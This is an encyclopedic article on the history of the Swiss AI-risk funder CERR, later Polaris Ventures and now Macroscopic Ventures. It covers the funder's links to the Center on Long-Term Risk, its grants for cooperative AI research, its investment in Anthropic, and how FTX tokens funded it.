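# Polaris Ventures: the Swiss funder once called the Center for Emerging Risk Research and now Macroscopic Ventures

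## Founding, purpose and ties to the Center on Long-Term Risk

Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit that makes grants and investments meant to improve the long-term future, many of them related to artificial intelligence. It began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, and was using its present name by May 2025. The July 2022 date comes from the edit history of a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. The funder lists 2019 as its founding year in its profile on the job board Idealist, *Macroscopic Ventures*. It has no connection with Polaris Partners, an American venture capital firm.

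The funder matters to AI safety partly because of its size and partly because of what it funded early. According to a later version of the EA Forum wiki entry *Macroscopic Ventures*, it gave around $30 million in grants in 2025 and had earlier invested in the Series A and Series B rounds of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The funder's own profile lists a team of 14 and up to $100 million a year in grants and investments. The funder has published little about how it chooses what to fund. Much of what outsiders know about its first years comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a small London research charity that advised it, received money from it and shared board members with it.

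### S-risks and why they led to AI

CLR exists to reduce s-risks, which are risks of future suffering on an astronomical scale, meaning far more than has existed on Earth so far. In practice, that much suffering would require a civilisation much larger or more powerful than the present one. S-risks differ from extinction risks because a future can contain a great many living beings and still go terribly for them.

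People with this worry turned to advanced AI because they expected it to determine what such a civilisation would be like. Giving What We Can's donor profile, *Center on Long-Term Risk*, lists among CLR's reasons that sufficiently advanced AI systems are likely to shape the future of civilisation profoundly. CLR then asked how a future shaped by AI might come to contain suffering on that scale, and its answer at the time was mostly conflict. According to CLR's *Our plans for 2020*, its work in 2019 was mainly on s-risks from conflicts involving advanced AI systems.

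AI could lead to conflict through bargaining failure, in which parties fail to agree and all end up worse off than under some available deal. Two AI systems acting for different people could fail in this way even if both were trying to reach an agreement. They might hold out for different splits because they apply different standards of fairness (game theorists call this an equilibrium selection problem), or they might start from different beliefs about whether the other is bluffing (a prior selection problem). The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* describes the remedy its staff were exploring, in which AI developers would coordinate in advance on the features of their systems that cause such failures.

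CLR's second focus for 2021 was malevolence. This covered people with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic, Machiavellian or sadistic traits who might gain great power, and the possibility that an AI system could develop a preference for creating suffering. CLR was less sure of this area, which it called a new cause, and planned to assess its importance relative to the work on conflict.

### Legal form and registered purpose

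The funder is a *Verein*, an association under Swiss law, with its seat in Basel. The members of a Swiss association can amend its statutes, including its purpose, while a Swiss foundation (*Stiftung*) is tied to the purpose in its founding deed and answers to a public supervisor. CLR's 2020 review calls CERR a "foundation" in the loose sense of a body that gives money away.

The organisation remained the same legal entity through its name changes. The Center for Emerging Risk Research's *Transparency* (2021) gives its Basel-Stadt commercial register number as CHE-455.562.321, and OnlineInfo.ch's *Macroscopic Ventures*, a printout of register data from June 2026, lists the same number under the present name.

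The association's purpose, registered in German, is to improve the quality of life of future generations as comprehensively as possible, above all by promoting research on how to avoid technological risks and the solutions that come out of it. The priority fields are artificial intelligence, decision and game theory, research on how to set priorities, moral philosophy and population ethics (the study of how to value futures with different numbers of people in them), and peace and conflict research. The association may carry out research itself as well as raise and award funds, in Switzerland and abroad, and must pursue its goals as cost-effectively as possible. The 2026 text also allows work for animals, which a short summary of the purpose from the CERR years, business-monitor.ch's *Center for Emerging Risk Research* (2021), does not mention.

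The term "s-risk" does not appear in the registered purpose or in three other descriptions of the organization. In a short statement to the Cooperative AI Foundation in 2021, CERR described itself as a Swiss nonprofit that enables and coordinates research on improving the quality of life of future generations. The Idealist profile refers to a future "guided by reason and compassion" and to reducing risks from fanatical ideologies and malevolent actors. Even the forum's wiki entry, which outsiders can edit, uses the phrase "existential risks from conflict" instead.

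So the claim that this is an s-risk funder is an inference, though a fairly good one. Decision theory, game theory, population ethics and conflict research are an odd set of topics for a general fund for future generations, but they are close to what CLR's researchers were working on. Two of the three priorities in the 2026 wiki entry, conflict and malevolent actors, were CLR's two focus areas for 2021. But "quality of life" is broader than preventing extreme suffering, and someone could endorse the registered purpose without giving s-risks any special weight. The people involved are stronger evidence for the link.

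### The people on both sides

CERR's transparency page listed four board members in 2021. CLR's annual reviews for 2020 and 2021 show that all four had held a position at CLR or were about to take one.

| Person | Post at CERR in 2021 | Position at CLR |
|---|---|---|
| Ruairi Donnelly | President | Chair of the board in 2021 |
| David Althaus | Vice-president | Board member until December 2021 |
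| Jonas Vollmer | Board member | Left the staff in June 2020; board member from December 2021 |
| Daniel Kestenholz | Board member | Part-time operations analyst until 2020 |

Donnelly co-founded the charity and, as an early employee of the crypto exchange FTX, had FTX send it a grant of the exchange's own tokens, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by the American Bankruptcy Institute. Althaus had both formal and intellectual ties to CLR. He and Tobias Baumann, who also sat on CLR's board, wrote the 2020 forum post that introduced malevolent actors as a cause area, and CLR credits the post with opening a new line of work for its staff.

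The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* lists five board members: Baumann, Donnelly, Vollmer, Max Daniel and Chi Nguyen. Two of them were also on CERR's board, the same number as before Vollmer took over from Althaus in December. CERR's president chaired the CLR board, whose main tasks were to decide the charity's leadership and structure and to settle conflicts at the highest level.

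CLR was not yet a separate legal entity at this point. According to its *Transparency* page, it started in 2013, took its present name in 2020, and remained a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity, until its operations moved to an independent British charity at the end of 2021.

The register data of June 2026 still list all four CERR board members, but they are poor evidence of who sits on the board today. Each of the four appears at least twice, and one of the entries for Kestenholz is marked "resigned", so the list evidently mixes old and current entries.

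### Advice in one direction, money in the other

In its review of 2020, published that December, CLR announced that some of its staff had begun to advise CERR and would start recommending grants as their capacity grew. CLR was "very excited" about the chance to increase the impact of its research. The start date is slightly unclear. CLR wrote in the 2020 review that the advising began "last year", but in its review of 2021 it said that it "started advising" CERR as planned, which may refer to the first grant recommendations.

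In the same review of 2020, CLR wrote that CERR had committed to contribute roughly its "fair share" of CLR's costs. CLR did not explain the phrase. Donors of this kind usually use it to mean a share proportional to their size among a project's likely supporters, so that no single donor pays for everything. CLR added that the money would not cover all its expenses and asked the public for another $550,000.

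The review does not include the sum, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. CLR had budgeted $1.83 million for 2021, or about $152,500 a month. It calculated that it could operate without new income for about 6.5 months on its own reserves, and for 7.3 months with CERR's commitments included. The extra 0.8 months corresponds to about $120,000, less than 7% of the year's budget. CLR must have used slightly different numbers in its own calculation, because its reserves of $950,000 would last 6.2 months at that monthly rate.

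CLR's dependence on CERR grew quickly after that. For 2021, CLR reported around $1.24 million in grants from CERR, about ten times the estimate above and equal to two thirds of its 2021 budget, though some of the money may have been meant for later years. In its review of 2021, CLR called its financial position good, primarily because of CERR, but warned that it might have serious difficulty keeping up its operations without continued support. Its net assets of about 2.07 million Swiss francs in December 2021 would have lasted 8.8 months, but CERR and another grantmaker, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, still owed it nearly 1.5 million of that. The rest would have covered about two and a half months.

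By the end of 2021, CLR was advising a funder it depended on heavily, and the funder's president chaired CLR's board. An adviser in this position may tell its client what the client wants to hear, and the client may find it awkward to cut the budget of an organisation that its own board members help to run. If the adviser looks for grantees among its acquaintances, it will miss equally good projects elsewhere, and other donors who take a grant as a sign of quality will learn less from it than they think.

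In its review of 2020, CLR planned to make more grants on its own initiative after investigating whole fields. A year later it described itself as "ambivalent" about its work for CERR. It was satisfied with the size and rigour of its recommendations, but it had made no progress on systematic investigations and had usually looked into opportunities it heard about through its existing network. CERR funded the Cooperative AI Foundation partly on CLR's advice, and three CLR staff then formed the team that set it up. CLR also acknowledged that it had no systematic evaluation of its own research, especially by outside experts, so CERR could not easily have used an independent assessment to check the quality of its adviser.

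Still, there was a reasonable case for the arrangement. Hardly anyone worked on s-risks in 2020 (CLR itself had about ten full-time-equivalent staff), so a new funder interested in the subject had few other places to go for advice. The money was private, and the two organisations had much the same goals, which left less room for one to exploit the other than there would be between a government and a contractor.

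CLR publicly disclosed both halves of the relationship, and its report on 2021 gave the figure for CERR's grants in the same sentence as its advisory work. It described CERR's decisions as based only "in part" on its recommendations, which implies that CERR exercised some judgement of its own. It also said that the CLR Fund, a separate pot for grants to individual researchers, would operate independently of CERR. The two were less separate in personnel than in money, since Vollmer had been one of the fund's managers until Stefan Torges, a CLR employee, replaced him during 2021. Neither annual review mentions a rule requiring shared board members to withdraw from decisions about the other organisation. Such a rule may have existed, but the reviews would have been a natural place to mention it.

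When the Center on Long-Term Risk posted its review of 2020 on the EA Forum, one reader called the cooperation with CERR "pretty exciting" and looked forward to CERR's expected announcement about its work. Another exchange was about whether CLR received money from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to smaller projects. The reply was that larger funders were a better fit for an organisation of CLR's size. CLR had few larger funders to choose from. In October 2026 it still listed CERR, now Macroscopic Ventures, among its institutional donors.

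### Reticence about s-risks

CLR thinks that drawing more attention to s-risks could itself do harm, and when reporting on 2021 it gave this as its reason for leaving much of its research unpublished. It had also worked out communication guidelines with Nick Beckstead of the Open Philanthropy Project, then one of the largest funders in the field. The guidelines advised people who focus on s-risks to present pessimistic views of the future with nuance, concentrate on practical questions where possible, and anticipate misunderstandings. CLR extended its commitment to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022.

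No public statement by the funder ties its avoidance of the term s-risk to the guidelines, and neither of CLR's reviews mentions CERR as a party to them. The funder's board membership might suggest a connection, but CLR itself put the term at the top of its annual reviews and held back particular findings instead, so a funder that merely followed CLR's policy could have used the term freely. The funder may have avoided it out of greater caution, or because its aims really were broader.

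## Grants for cooperation between AI systems and the investment in Anthropic, 2021

CERR's largest grants in 2021 went to cooperative AI, which is research on how AI systems, and the people they act for, can reach and keep agreements that benefit all sides. Failures of cooperation could lead to extreme suffering through threats. An AI system can seek a concession by threatening whatever its counterpart cares about most, which may be the welfare of others. If the counterpart refuses, the system might make others suffer to keep its threats credible. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) had set out a research programme for CLR on technical and political ways to avoid conflict between powerful AI systems. Bargaining failure was one of the routes to conflict that CLR's staff studied most closely.

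### How two reasonable systems fail to agree

Suppose two companies could earn $100 million from a joint project, and each leaves the negotiation to an AI system. One company supplies 70% of the data. Its system applies the rule that partners should share profits in proportion to their contributions, so it demands $70 million. The other company's system applies the rule that partners should split profits evenly, so it demands $50 million. Together the demands exceed the available profit by $20 million. If neither system lowers its demand, the project collapses and both companies get nothing, although either split would have left both better off.

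Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, using a game where two players each choose option B or option S. They get something only if they choose the same option, but B is much better for the first player. Each of the last three columns below shows the outcomes' scores under a different standard of fairness.

| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total | Lower payoff | Product |
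|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose S | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Shared coin toss between B and S (average) | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Different choices | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who wants the highest total payoff will choose B, and someone who wants the worse-off player to do as well as possible will choose S. Someone who wants the highest product of the payoffs, a standard that goes back to the mathematician John Nash, will choose the coin toss. All three standards are impartial, meaning that the choice would be the same if the players swapped places. Two developers could therefore each train a system on a defensible idea of fairness and still end up in the bottom row.

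The researchers then trained simple learning agents on a repeated version of this game and on a grid game with coins that poses a similar problem. For comparison, they used the repeated prisoner's dilemma and another coin game, which both have one obvious way to cooperate. Agents trained separately usually cooperated in the comparison games. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they shared a standard of fairness, and much worse if they did not. In the coin version, some agents punished their partner for following a different standard, as if it had cheated.

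Giving each agent a list of acceptable standards helped. When an agent detected that its partner was following a different standard, it picked again at random from its own list, and cooperation then broke down only if the two lists had nothing in common. But a stubborn partner could exploit this flexibility. An agent that accepted either maximising the total or favouring equality ended up favouring equality whenever its partner accepted nothing else. A developer can therefore gain by building a stubborn system while others build flexible ones, but if every developer does so, the deals fail again.

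This trade-off is a reason to doubt that more capable systems would solve the problem on their own. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, written for CLR in March 2021, Torges argued that aligning each system with its developer's goals would not be enough, and that developers could not safely leave the problem to the systems. He thought developers were better placed to coordinate than the more far-sighted systems that would come after them, though he did not consider success guaranteed.

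The experiments cannot settle whether more capable systems would find a mediator or agree on a coin toss, as a sceptic might expect because conflict is wasteful. The agents were very simple and could not discuss their disagreement. They also knew each other's payoffs, which made their task easier than most real negotiations. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) raises the possibility that advanced AIs could make credible commitments that humans cannot, which could help them keep a fair agreement but also make their threats more dangerous.

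### The grants of 2021

In early May 2021, CERR committed $15 million to establish the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on what it calls the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI. Funding a new research field fits fairly well with the Center on Long-Term Risk's view at the end of 2021 that its best candidate interventions against s-risks were either indirect, such as further research, or too uncertain to carry out yet. An early version of the foundation's website listed CERR's president, Ruairi Donnelly, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as prospective trustees.

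CERR committed another $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University in September 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*. The grant was for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, led by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*, Conitzer acknowledged that independent AI systems did not yet interact in many situations, but worried that they would in a lot more. CERR said it funded the lab because AI would play a growing role in society and cooperative intelligence should be an important part of it.

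The lab works on a version of game theory suited to AI agents. According to Conitzer's profile at the Future of Life Institute, *Prof. Vincent Conitzer*, developers can make such agents fundamentally unlike human strategists, which may offer new ways to avoid bad outcomes. For example, AI systems could be transparent enough to each other to cooperate even when each starts out with private information, a possibility CLR planned to study in 2022. The new foundation gave the lab a further $500,000, its first major grant according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements*. Since the foundation's money came from CERR, CERR in effect funded the whole $3.5 million.

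The roughly $1.24 million that CERR gave CLR in 2021 probably went towards CLR's general costs, since CLR did not name a particular project for it. Three of the six people who wrote the paper on normative disagreement worked at CLR. CERR was therefore helping to fund research on why AI systems might fail to cooperate, as well as new institutions to work on the problem.

CERR also funded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that left the University of Oxford in 2021. In its review of that year, GovAI thanked CERR and four other funders but didn't say how much each gave. GovAI's *Conflict of Interest* page later named CERR among its main institutional funders, although most of its money had come from Open Philanthropy. GovAI does not say when it received CERR's grant, so 2021 is likely but not certain. GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, also led the paper *Open Problems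 in Cooperative AI*, which GovAI credits with bringing about the $15 million foundation.

### Owning part of an AI developer

CERR invested in Anthropic at least twice. Anthropic (2021) announced its $124 million Series A round on 28 May. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round, and CERR was among the other investors. Sam Bankman-Fried, the chief executive of FTX, led the $580 million Series B, and Anthropic again named CERR as a participant. Founder Lodge's company directory entry, *Anthropic*, dates the Series B to 2 May 2022 but also lists it under February 2023. Anthropic did not disclose how much CERR paid in either round, and CERR does not appear to have published its reasons for investing.

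A safety-minded funder might buy such shares for two main reasons. First, Anthropic said it would spend the Series A money on making large AI systems more steerable, interpretable and robust, which required more computing power than most charities could afford. Second, shares in an AI company, unlike a grant, may return more money than the funder put in. They would probably rise most in value if AI advanced quickly, which is also when a funder worried about AI would most want money to give away.

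The most obvious objection is that the money could speed up the development of dangerous technology. In 2021 Amodei expected Anthropic to concentrate on research in the immediate term, but the company went on to sell its Claude models and compete with other developers. CERR could have replied that Anthropic would have found the money elsewhere. That may well be true, but in that case CERR's money bought little extra safety research, and its main effect was whatever CERR earned on the shares.

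CERR had a more specific reason to hesitate. Its cooperative AI grants were meant to address the danger that separately developed systems would fail to reach agreements, and helping to launch another developer added to the number of such systems. But a developer whose leaders took the problem seriously might make it easier for the industry to agree on common standards. Amodei's place on the list of prospective trustees suggests he had at least some interest in the problem, although the Cooperative AI Foundation's later list of trustees does not include him.

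Owning shares in an AI company also gave CERR a conflict of interest, since it was funding research on how to govern AI companies at the same time. GovAI does not accept donations from for-profit organisations, but the rule does not cover a nonprofit that owns shares in one. When a reader of GovAI's review asked about a different, anonymous donor, GovAI answered that the donor was a nonprofit whose funding came from outside the AI industry. CERR's original wealth also came from outside the industry, but it stood to gain if Anthropic did well. GovAI says it refuses donations that it believes might compromise its independence, and there is no public evidence that CERR tried to influence its work. However, the review page does not mention that one of GovAI's main funders had a stake in an AI developer.

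Some people who think about long-term philanthropy have since also raised a problem with the financial argument. If many donors with similar goals hold Anthropic shares, they will all have a lot of money in the same circumstances, and each additional dollar will do less good. This was probably a smaller concern in 2021, when the company was new. The financial argument still seems the easier of the two arguments for buying the shares to defend, because it works even for a small investor with no influence over the company.

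### CLR's view of its own advice

In its review of 2021, CLR listed Anthropic, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Carnegie Mellon lab as investments or grants that CERR made based in part on CLR's recommendations. Given the year, the Anthropic investment must be the Series A, and there is no similar statement about the Series B.

In that review, CLR asked whether it had "recommended impactful grants". It was satisfied with the grants' size and rigour, but neither shows impact, and it was too early to know what the grants had achieved.

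CLR admitted that it had relied on its existing network instead of investigating systematically. This admission is more convincing than the praise, because CLR depended on the funder and had no obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness in the service it provided. The grants also suggest that CLR relied on its network. Dafoe founded GovAI, was a prospective trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation, and wrote the normative disagreement paper with CLR's researchers.

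In such a small field, the best opportunities may have been within CLR's network. But CLR had not made a systematic comparison, so it could not show that $15 million would do more good in cooperative AI than in another area. Its work on malevolent actors, an obvious alternative, had progressed less than planned because a key staff member was ill for most of the year.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation's record to 2026

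By December 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation had listed twelve research grants worth about $3.1 million at the exchange rates of the time. This was around a fifth of CERR's original commitment, though the foundation also spent money on staff, events and scholarships. Some of the grants were for work close to the bargaining problem. Researchers at the University of Washington and Berkeley received $450,000 to study negotiation and cooperation in large language models, and Ariel Procaccia at Harvard received $233,264 to study how an AI system could act for a whole group, using either voting or the product of people's payoffs. Another grant paid for a contest at a 2023 machine learning conference, where 117 teams submitted agents that had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

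More than a third of the $3.1 million went to projects led or co-led by three people who now advise the foundation: Conitzer, Jakob Foerster of Oxford and Natasha Jaques of the University of Washington. This suggests that the foundation drew on a fairly close network, much as CLR had, but it is not necessarily a sign of favouritism, since all three are prominent researchers in a small field. In July 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation listed five more grants, including £74,344 for a researcher at CLR to study how AI systems might acquire goals such as spite. Clifton, who wrote CLR's 2020 research agenda, is now both a grantmaker at Macroscopic Ventures and a trustee of the foundation.

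The foundation acknowledges that its research could backfire. An AI system that understands others well may be better at deceiving them, and one that can commit to an agreement may also be able to commit to a threat. This is especially serious for an s-risk funder, since threats are a large part of what it is trying to prevent. The foundation therefore favours work that improves cooperation more than it improves harmful abilities, but it can be hard to tell in advance which work will do that. One of its 2025 grants went to Uppsala University for ways to measure AI systems' ability to coerce, which might help.

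There is little evidence so far on whether any of this has worked. Tilli (2025), in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, wrote for the Cooperative AI Foundation that it was still early to draw conclusions about the long-term impact of many of its grants. She mostly reported activity and participants' opinions. For example, 74% of those who attended the 2024 summer school said it had increased their motivation to pursue a career in cooperative AI. The foundation's list of posts up to September 2026 includes no evaluation by outsiders. Interest in the field seems to be growing, since 240 people applied for the 14 doctoral fellowships, according to the foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, but that is better evidence about the supply of researchers than about the safety of AI systems.

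On 11 June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, with other funders, opened a call for research proposals worth up to $10 million, about three times the value of all the grants it had listed by the end of 2024. Its announcement, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, lists a philanthropic science funder, an AI developer and a British government research agency as partners, with support from Google's charitable arm, but does not give each partner's share. Researchers could apply for up to $1 million each, and the foundation expected to announce the awards in autumn 2026.

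The call is about the risks from large numbers of AI agents deployed by different people and companies. It covers realistic test environments, the behaviour of agent networks, the systems agents use to establish identity and make commitments, and methods of oversight. This scope is broader than the worry about bargaining that led CLR to the subject. A report the foundation released in February 2025 had already treated conflict as one of three kinds of failure, alongside miscoordination and collusion.

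In its 2026 advertisement for a *Chief Executive Officer*, the foundation wrote that its activities, research priorities and even its understanding of cooperative AI might need to evolve. It asked the new chief executive to build "a diversified funding base". Fernández Ashman (2026) announced in *CAIF Appoints First CEO* that Brigit Goebelbecker, a strategist at the UK AI Security Institute, would take the post in October.

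## The first change of name, the FTX tokens and the fall in assets, 2022–2023

CERR amended its statutes on 1 July 2022 and became Polaris Ventures. The Swiss official gazette published the change on 1 September, according to register notices collected by Moneyhouse, a Swiss company database. The notice lists a new name but no new purpose, and it gives no reason for the change. The funder does not seem to have explained its choice publicly, unless it did so on its website at the time. It may have chosen "Ventures" because it had started to buy shares in companies, but this is a guess.

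The crypto exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, four months after the charity changed its name, so the change was not an attempt to escape the scandal. The scandal still affected the charity because most of its money had come from FTX's own token.

### How the charity got its tokens

In February 2023, the *Wall Street Journal* reported where the money came from. The fullest summary of its article is the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*. Ruairi Donnelly, the charity's president, was one of the first employees of Alameda Research, a trading firm closely tied to FTX, and became FTX's chief of staff when the exchange launched in 2019. FTX introduced a token, FTT, for use on its platform and let early employees buy it for 5 cents each, a few weeks before public trading opened at $1.

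Donnelly asked FTX to exchange $562,000 of salary for tokens and to send them to the charity. The sums are simple:

- $562,000 ÷ $0.05 per token = 11.24 million tokens
- 11.24 million tokens × $1 = $11.24 million

The gift was therefore worth twenty times as much on paper when trading opened. The charity could not have sold all its tokens at that price, since offering 11 million units of a new coin would have pushed the price down. But it made millions of dollars from sales in 2019 and 2020, while Donnelly still worked at FTX. According to CryptoPotato, a cryptocurrency news site, Donnelly left FTX and Alameda later in 2020 to spend more time on the charity.

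Donnelly's lawyer, Jason Halperin, replied that the tokens stood for unpaid wages and had never belonged to the exchange. He added that Donnelly had done nothing wrong and that nobody had accused him of misconduct, according to *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*, a notice on the website of Halperin's law firm, Mintz. CryptoPotato also reports Halperin's statement that Donnelly had planned to give away part of his income since joining Alameda in 2017, and that a colleague donated another $30,000 worth of FTT.

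It mattered whose tokens they were because the people running FTX's bankruptcy wanted donations back. They had announced in December 2022 that they would sue recipients who refused, according to CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec's charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds*. The charity's financial statements described the tokens as a grant from FTX. If FTX had given away its own property, its creditors might have had an argument for recovering it. If Donnelly had earned the tokens by working, FTX had paid an employee and sent the payment where the employee wanted it. The tokens can be accurately described both as a grant from FTX and as Donnelly's earnings, because an employer that forwards someone's wages to a charity may well appear in the charity's books as the donor. None of the press reports mentions a lawsuit against Polaris.

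The reports describe a discount that FTX offered to its early staff. The American Bankruptcy Institute's headline refers to "insider" prices, which can suggest illegal trading on secret information, while the law firm's headline refers to "employee" prices. A fair criticism is that the charity profited from a deal unavailable to the public, many of whom later lost money on FTX.

### A fortune that shrank before FTX failed

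The best-known figures for the charity's wealth come from the EA Forum wiki entry. The last row of the table comes from the *Wall Street Journal*, as CryptoPotato reported it.

| Date | Reported wealth | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | $45 million | |
| Late May 2021 | $350 million, mostly illiquid | Almost eightfold rise |
| September 2021 | $550 million, mostly illiquid | Up 57% |
| July 2022 | $200 million | Down 64% |
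| February 2023 | $150 million, including $30 million frozen at FTX | Down 25% |

The wiki figures are weakly sourced. The EA Forum entry cited CLR's review of 2020 for the $45 million, but that post contains no figure for CERR's wealth. The editor who added the $350 million also added a reference to CERR's "Transparency" page, which may be the source of the number. A surviving abstract of that page covers only CERR's legal form and board. The two later figures have no citation of their own.

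Proper accounts exist, but Polaris does not appear to have published them, and Swiss associations generally don't have to. Moneyhouse lists an auditor, Balfina Revision AG, from October 2020, and the *Wall Street Journal* drew on the charity's financial statements. The wiki figures probably show the general direction correctly, since their trend fits fairly well with the newspaper's figure for 2023, but they are not reliable for exact amounts.

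If these figures are roughly right, most of the loss happened before FTX collapsed. The $200 million figure dates from 22 July 2022, according to the EA Forum entry's edit history, and $350 million had gone by then. The later loss, up to February 2023, was about $50 million. The first drop may have been larger than $350 million, because the 2021 figures are for equity (assets minus debts), while the 2022 figure is for assets. Equity in July 2022 was therefore $200 million at most.

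Grants can explain only a small part of the drop. CERR's known commitments in 2021 to the Cooperative AI Foundation, Carnegie Mellon University and CLR came to about $19 million, or 5% of the drop. Buying shares in Anthropic would not have reduced CERR's wealth at the time, since it would have swapped cash for shares of the same value. Most likely, the market value of its holdings fell. Crypto prices dropped sharply in the first half of 2022, and according to CryptoPotato, most of the charity's wealth could be traced to Donnelly's original gift of FTT.

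The charity had probably diversified a good deal by November 2022, when FTT lost most of its value. It had sold tokens from the start and had put some of the proceeds into AI companies, including Anthropic. If it had held nearly everything in FTT, its assets could hardly have gone from $200 million in July 2022 to $150 million in February 2023. Shares in a private company are hard to value, though, and the 2023 figure may depend on how they were valued.

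In hindsight, keeping so much in one asset for so long paid off very well. If the charity had sold every token at the opening price, it would have had about $11 million, less than it later promised to the Cooperative AI Foundation alone. After all its losses, it still had more than ten times that $11 million. A philanthropist can also reasonably take more risk than a family saving for retirement, because other donors support the same cause and one donor's loss may matter little to the cause as a whole.

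This argument works less well for a funder that dominates a small field such as s-risk research. If such a funder loses half its money, there may be nobody to replace it, and if its money suddenly doubles, the extra is hard to spend well because the field has a limited number of researchers. Such swings also make planning difficult. CERR committed $15 million to cooperative AI in May 2021, when that was about 4% of its reported wealth. The same sum was a third of its reported wealth in late 2020 and 7.5% in July 2022. A funder that sets its budget by the peak value of its holdings may struggle to keep its promises a year later, especially if it cannot easily sell those holdings.

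The charity was also likely to run into trouble at the same time as everyone else. FTX came under scrutiny when the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda's balance sheet relied heavily on FTT, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). The team of the FTX Future Fund, one of the exchange's two philanthropic arms, resigned that November. Organisations that had hoped to turn from the charity to the Future Fund, or the reverse, would have found both in trouble.

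### The account at FTX

According to CryptoPotato, Polaris also had about $30 million of its $150 million in an FTX account when the exchange filed for bankruptcy and froze withdrawals. This risk was separate from the price of FTT, because account holders could lose access to their money even if they had never bought the token.

Customers in this position have a claim against the bankrupt company and must wait to see how much it can repay. They can also sell the claim to an investor, who immediately pays a fraction of its face value and keeps whatever the company eventually pays out. CryptoPotato reports that Donnelly was looking for such a buyer, at a price of "cents on the dollar". At 15 cents on the dollar, for example, Polaris would have received $4.5 million for its $30 million claim.

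Secondary reports of the *Wall Street Journal* article differ on what the $150 million was. CryptoSlate describes it first as the charity's profit from selling FTT and later as its total assets. CryptoPotato describes it only as total assets and gives the frozen share as 20%, which matches $30 million out of $150 million. CryptoPotato's version is more plausible. Neither site reports that the charity was trying to recover $150 million from FTX.

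CryptoSlate also writes that Polaris had filed a motion to unlock the account, and that Halperin made his remarks about the tokens in a court filing on 14 February, but Halperin's firm says he made them to the *Wall Street Journal*. The site may have mistaken a newspaper interview for a court document, in which case there may have been no motion either. The American Bankruptcy Institute's summary says only that Donnelly was trying to get a little more out of the frozen account.

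The press coverage does not establish whether Polaris found a buyer, kept its claim or got any of the money back. The answer may be in the bankruptcy court's records of claims.

### CLR's shortfall

A year after warning of its dependence on CERR, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) wrote in its review of 2022 that "recent events" had caused a short-term funding shortfall. It cut its original 2023 budget by 30%, and staff took voluntary pay cuts. These and other savings stretched its reserves to cover six months of spending, compared with almost nine months a year earlier.

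CLR asked donors for at least $750,000, which would pay for three more months and give it time to seek a grant from a large institutional funder in the first half of 2023. With $2.17 million, it could reverse some of the cuts and have a year's reserves. One reader asked whether a donation might achieve nothing if CLR missed its target. CLR answered that this would happen only if it became insolvent in the short term, which it considered very unlikely, but that it might have to shrink.

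The table gives some idea of where the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) saved. It compares selected lines in CLR's *Budget January – December 2022* and *Budget January – December 2023*.

| Item | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross salaries | £1,068,070 | £718,366 | −33% |
| Employer pension contributions | £79,572 | £5,874 | −93% |
| Travel | £68,200 | £12,500 | −82% |
| Research contractors | £51,279 | £0 | −100% |
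| Office catering | £40,100 | £60,000 | +50% |

Total salaries fell partly because of the pay cuts and partly because some staff had left. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of CLR's three lead researchers, had gone to OpenAI early in 2022. CLR had planned to do more to build a community of people interested in s-risks, but it now expected to scale back those plans unless it got more money. Its introductory course, summer fellowship and retreat would go ahead only if it could afford them.

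CLR mentioned neither Polaris nor FTX in its explanation of the shortfall, and no other source establishes a link. A link is plausible, though, because CLR depended on Polaris, which had just lost access to a fifth of its assets. Donnelly still chaired CLR's board, which discussed the charity's overall finances during 2022, so at least one person knew the situation at both organizations.

But there are other possible explanations. CLR may have been hoping for money from the FTX Future Fund, or from individual donors who had lost their own savings in crypto. Polaris could also have afforded to keep supporting it. CLR's whole budget was around £2 million a year, about 2% of the roughly $120 million that Polaris had outside FTX, although much of that may have been in shares it could not readily sell. The risk that its main funder would give less in future was a larger danger to CLR than unpaid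 bills. At the end of 2021 CERR owed it about 270,000 Swiss francs, according to a CLR footnote, which would have paid for a little over a month of its work.

Polaris continued to fund CLR. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Trustees' report* (2022) states that Polaris "provides funding" to CLR, but that CLR had advised on Polaris's grants "in the past". The advisory work therefore seems to have ended by the time of the report, although CLR had planned to continue it in 2022, and CLR did not give a reason. CLR's review of 2021 had a section on grant recommendations to Polaris, but its review of 2022 does not.

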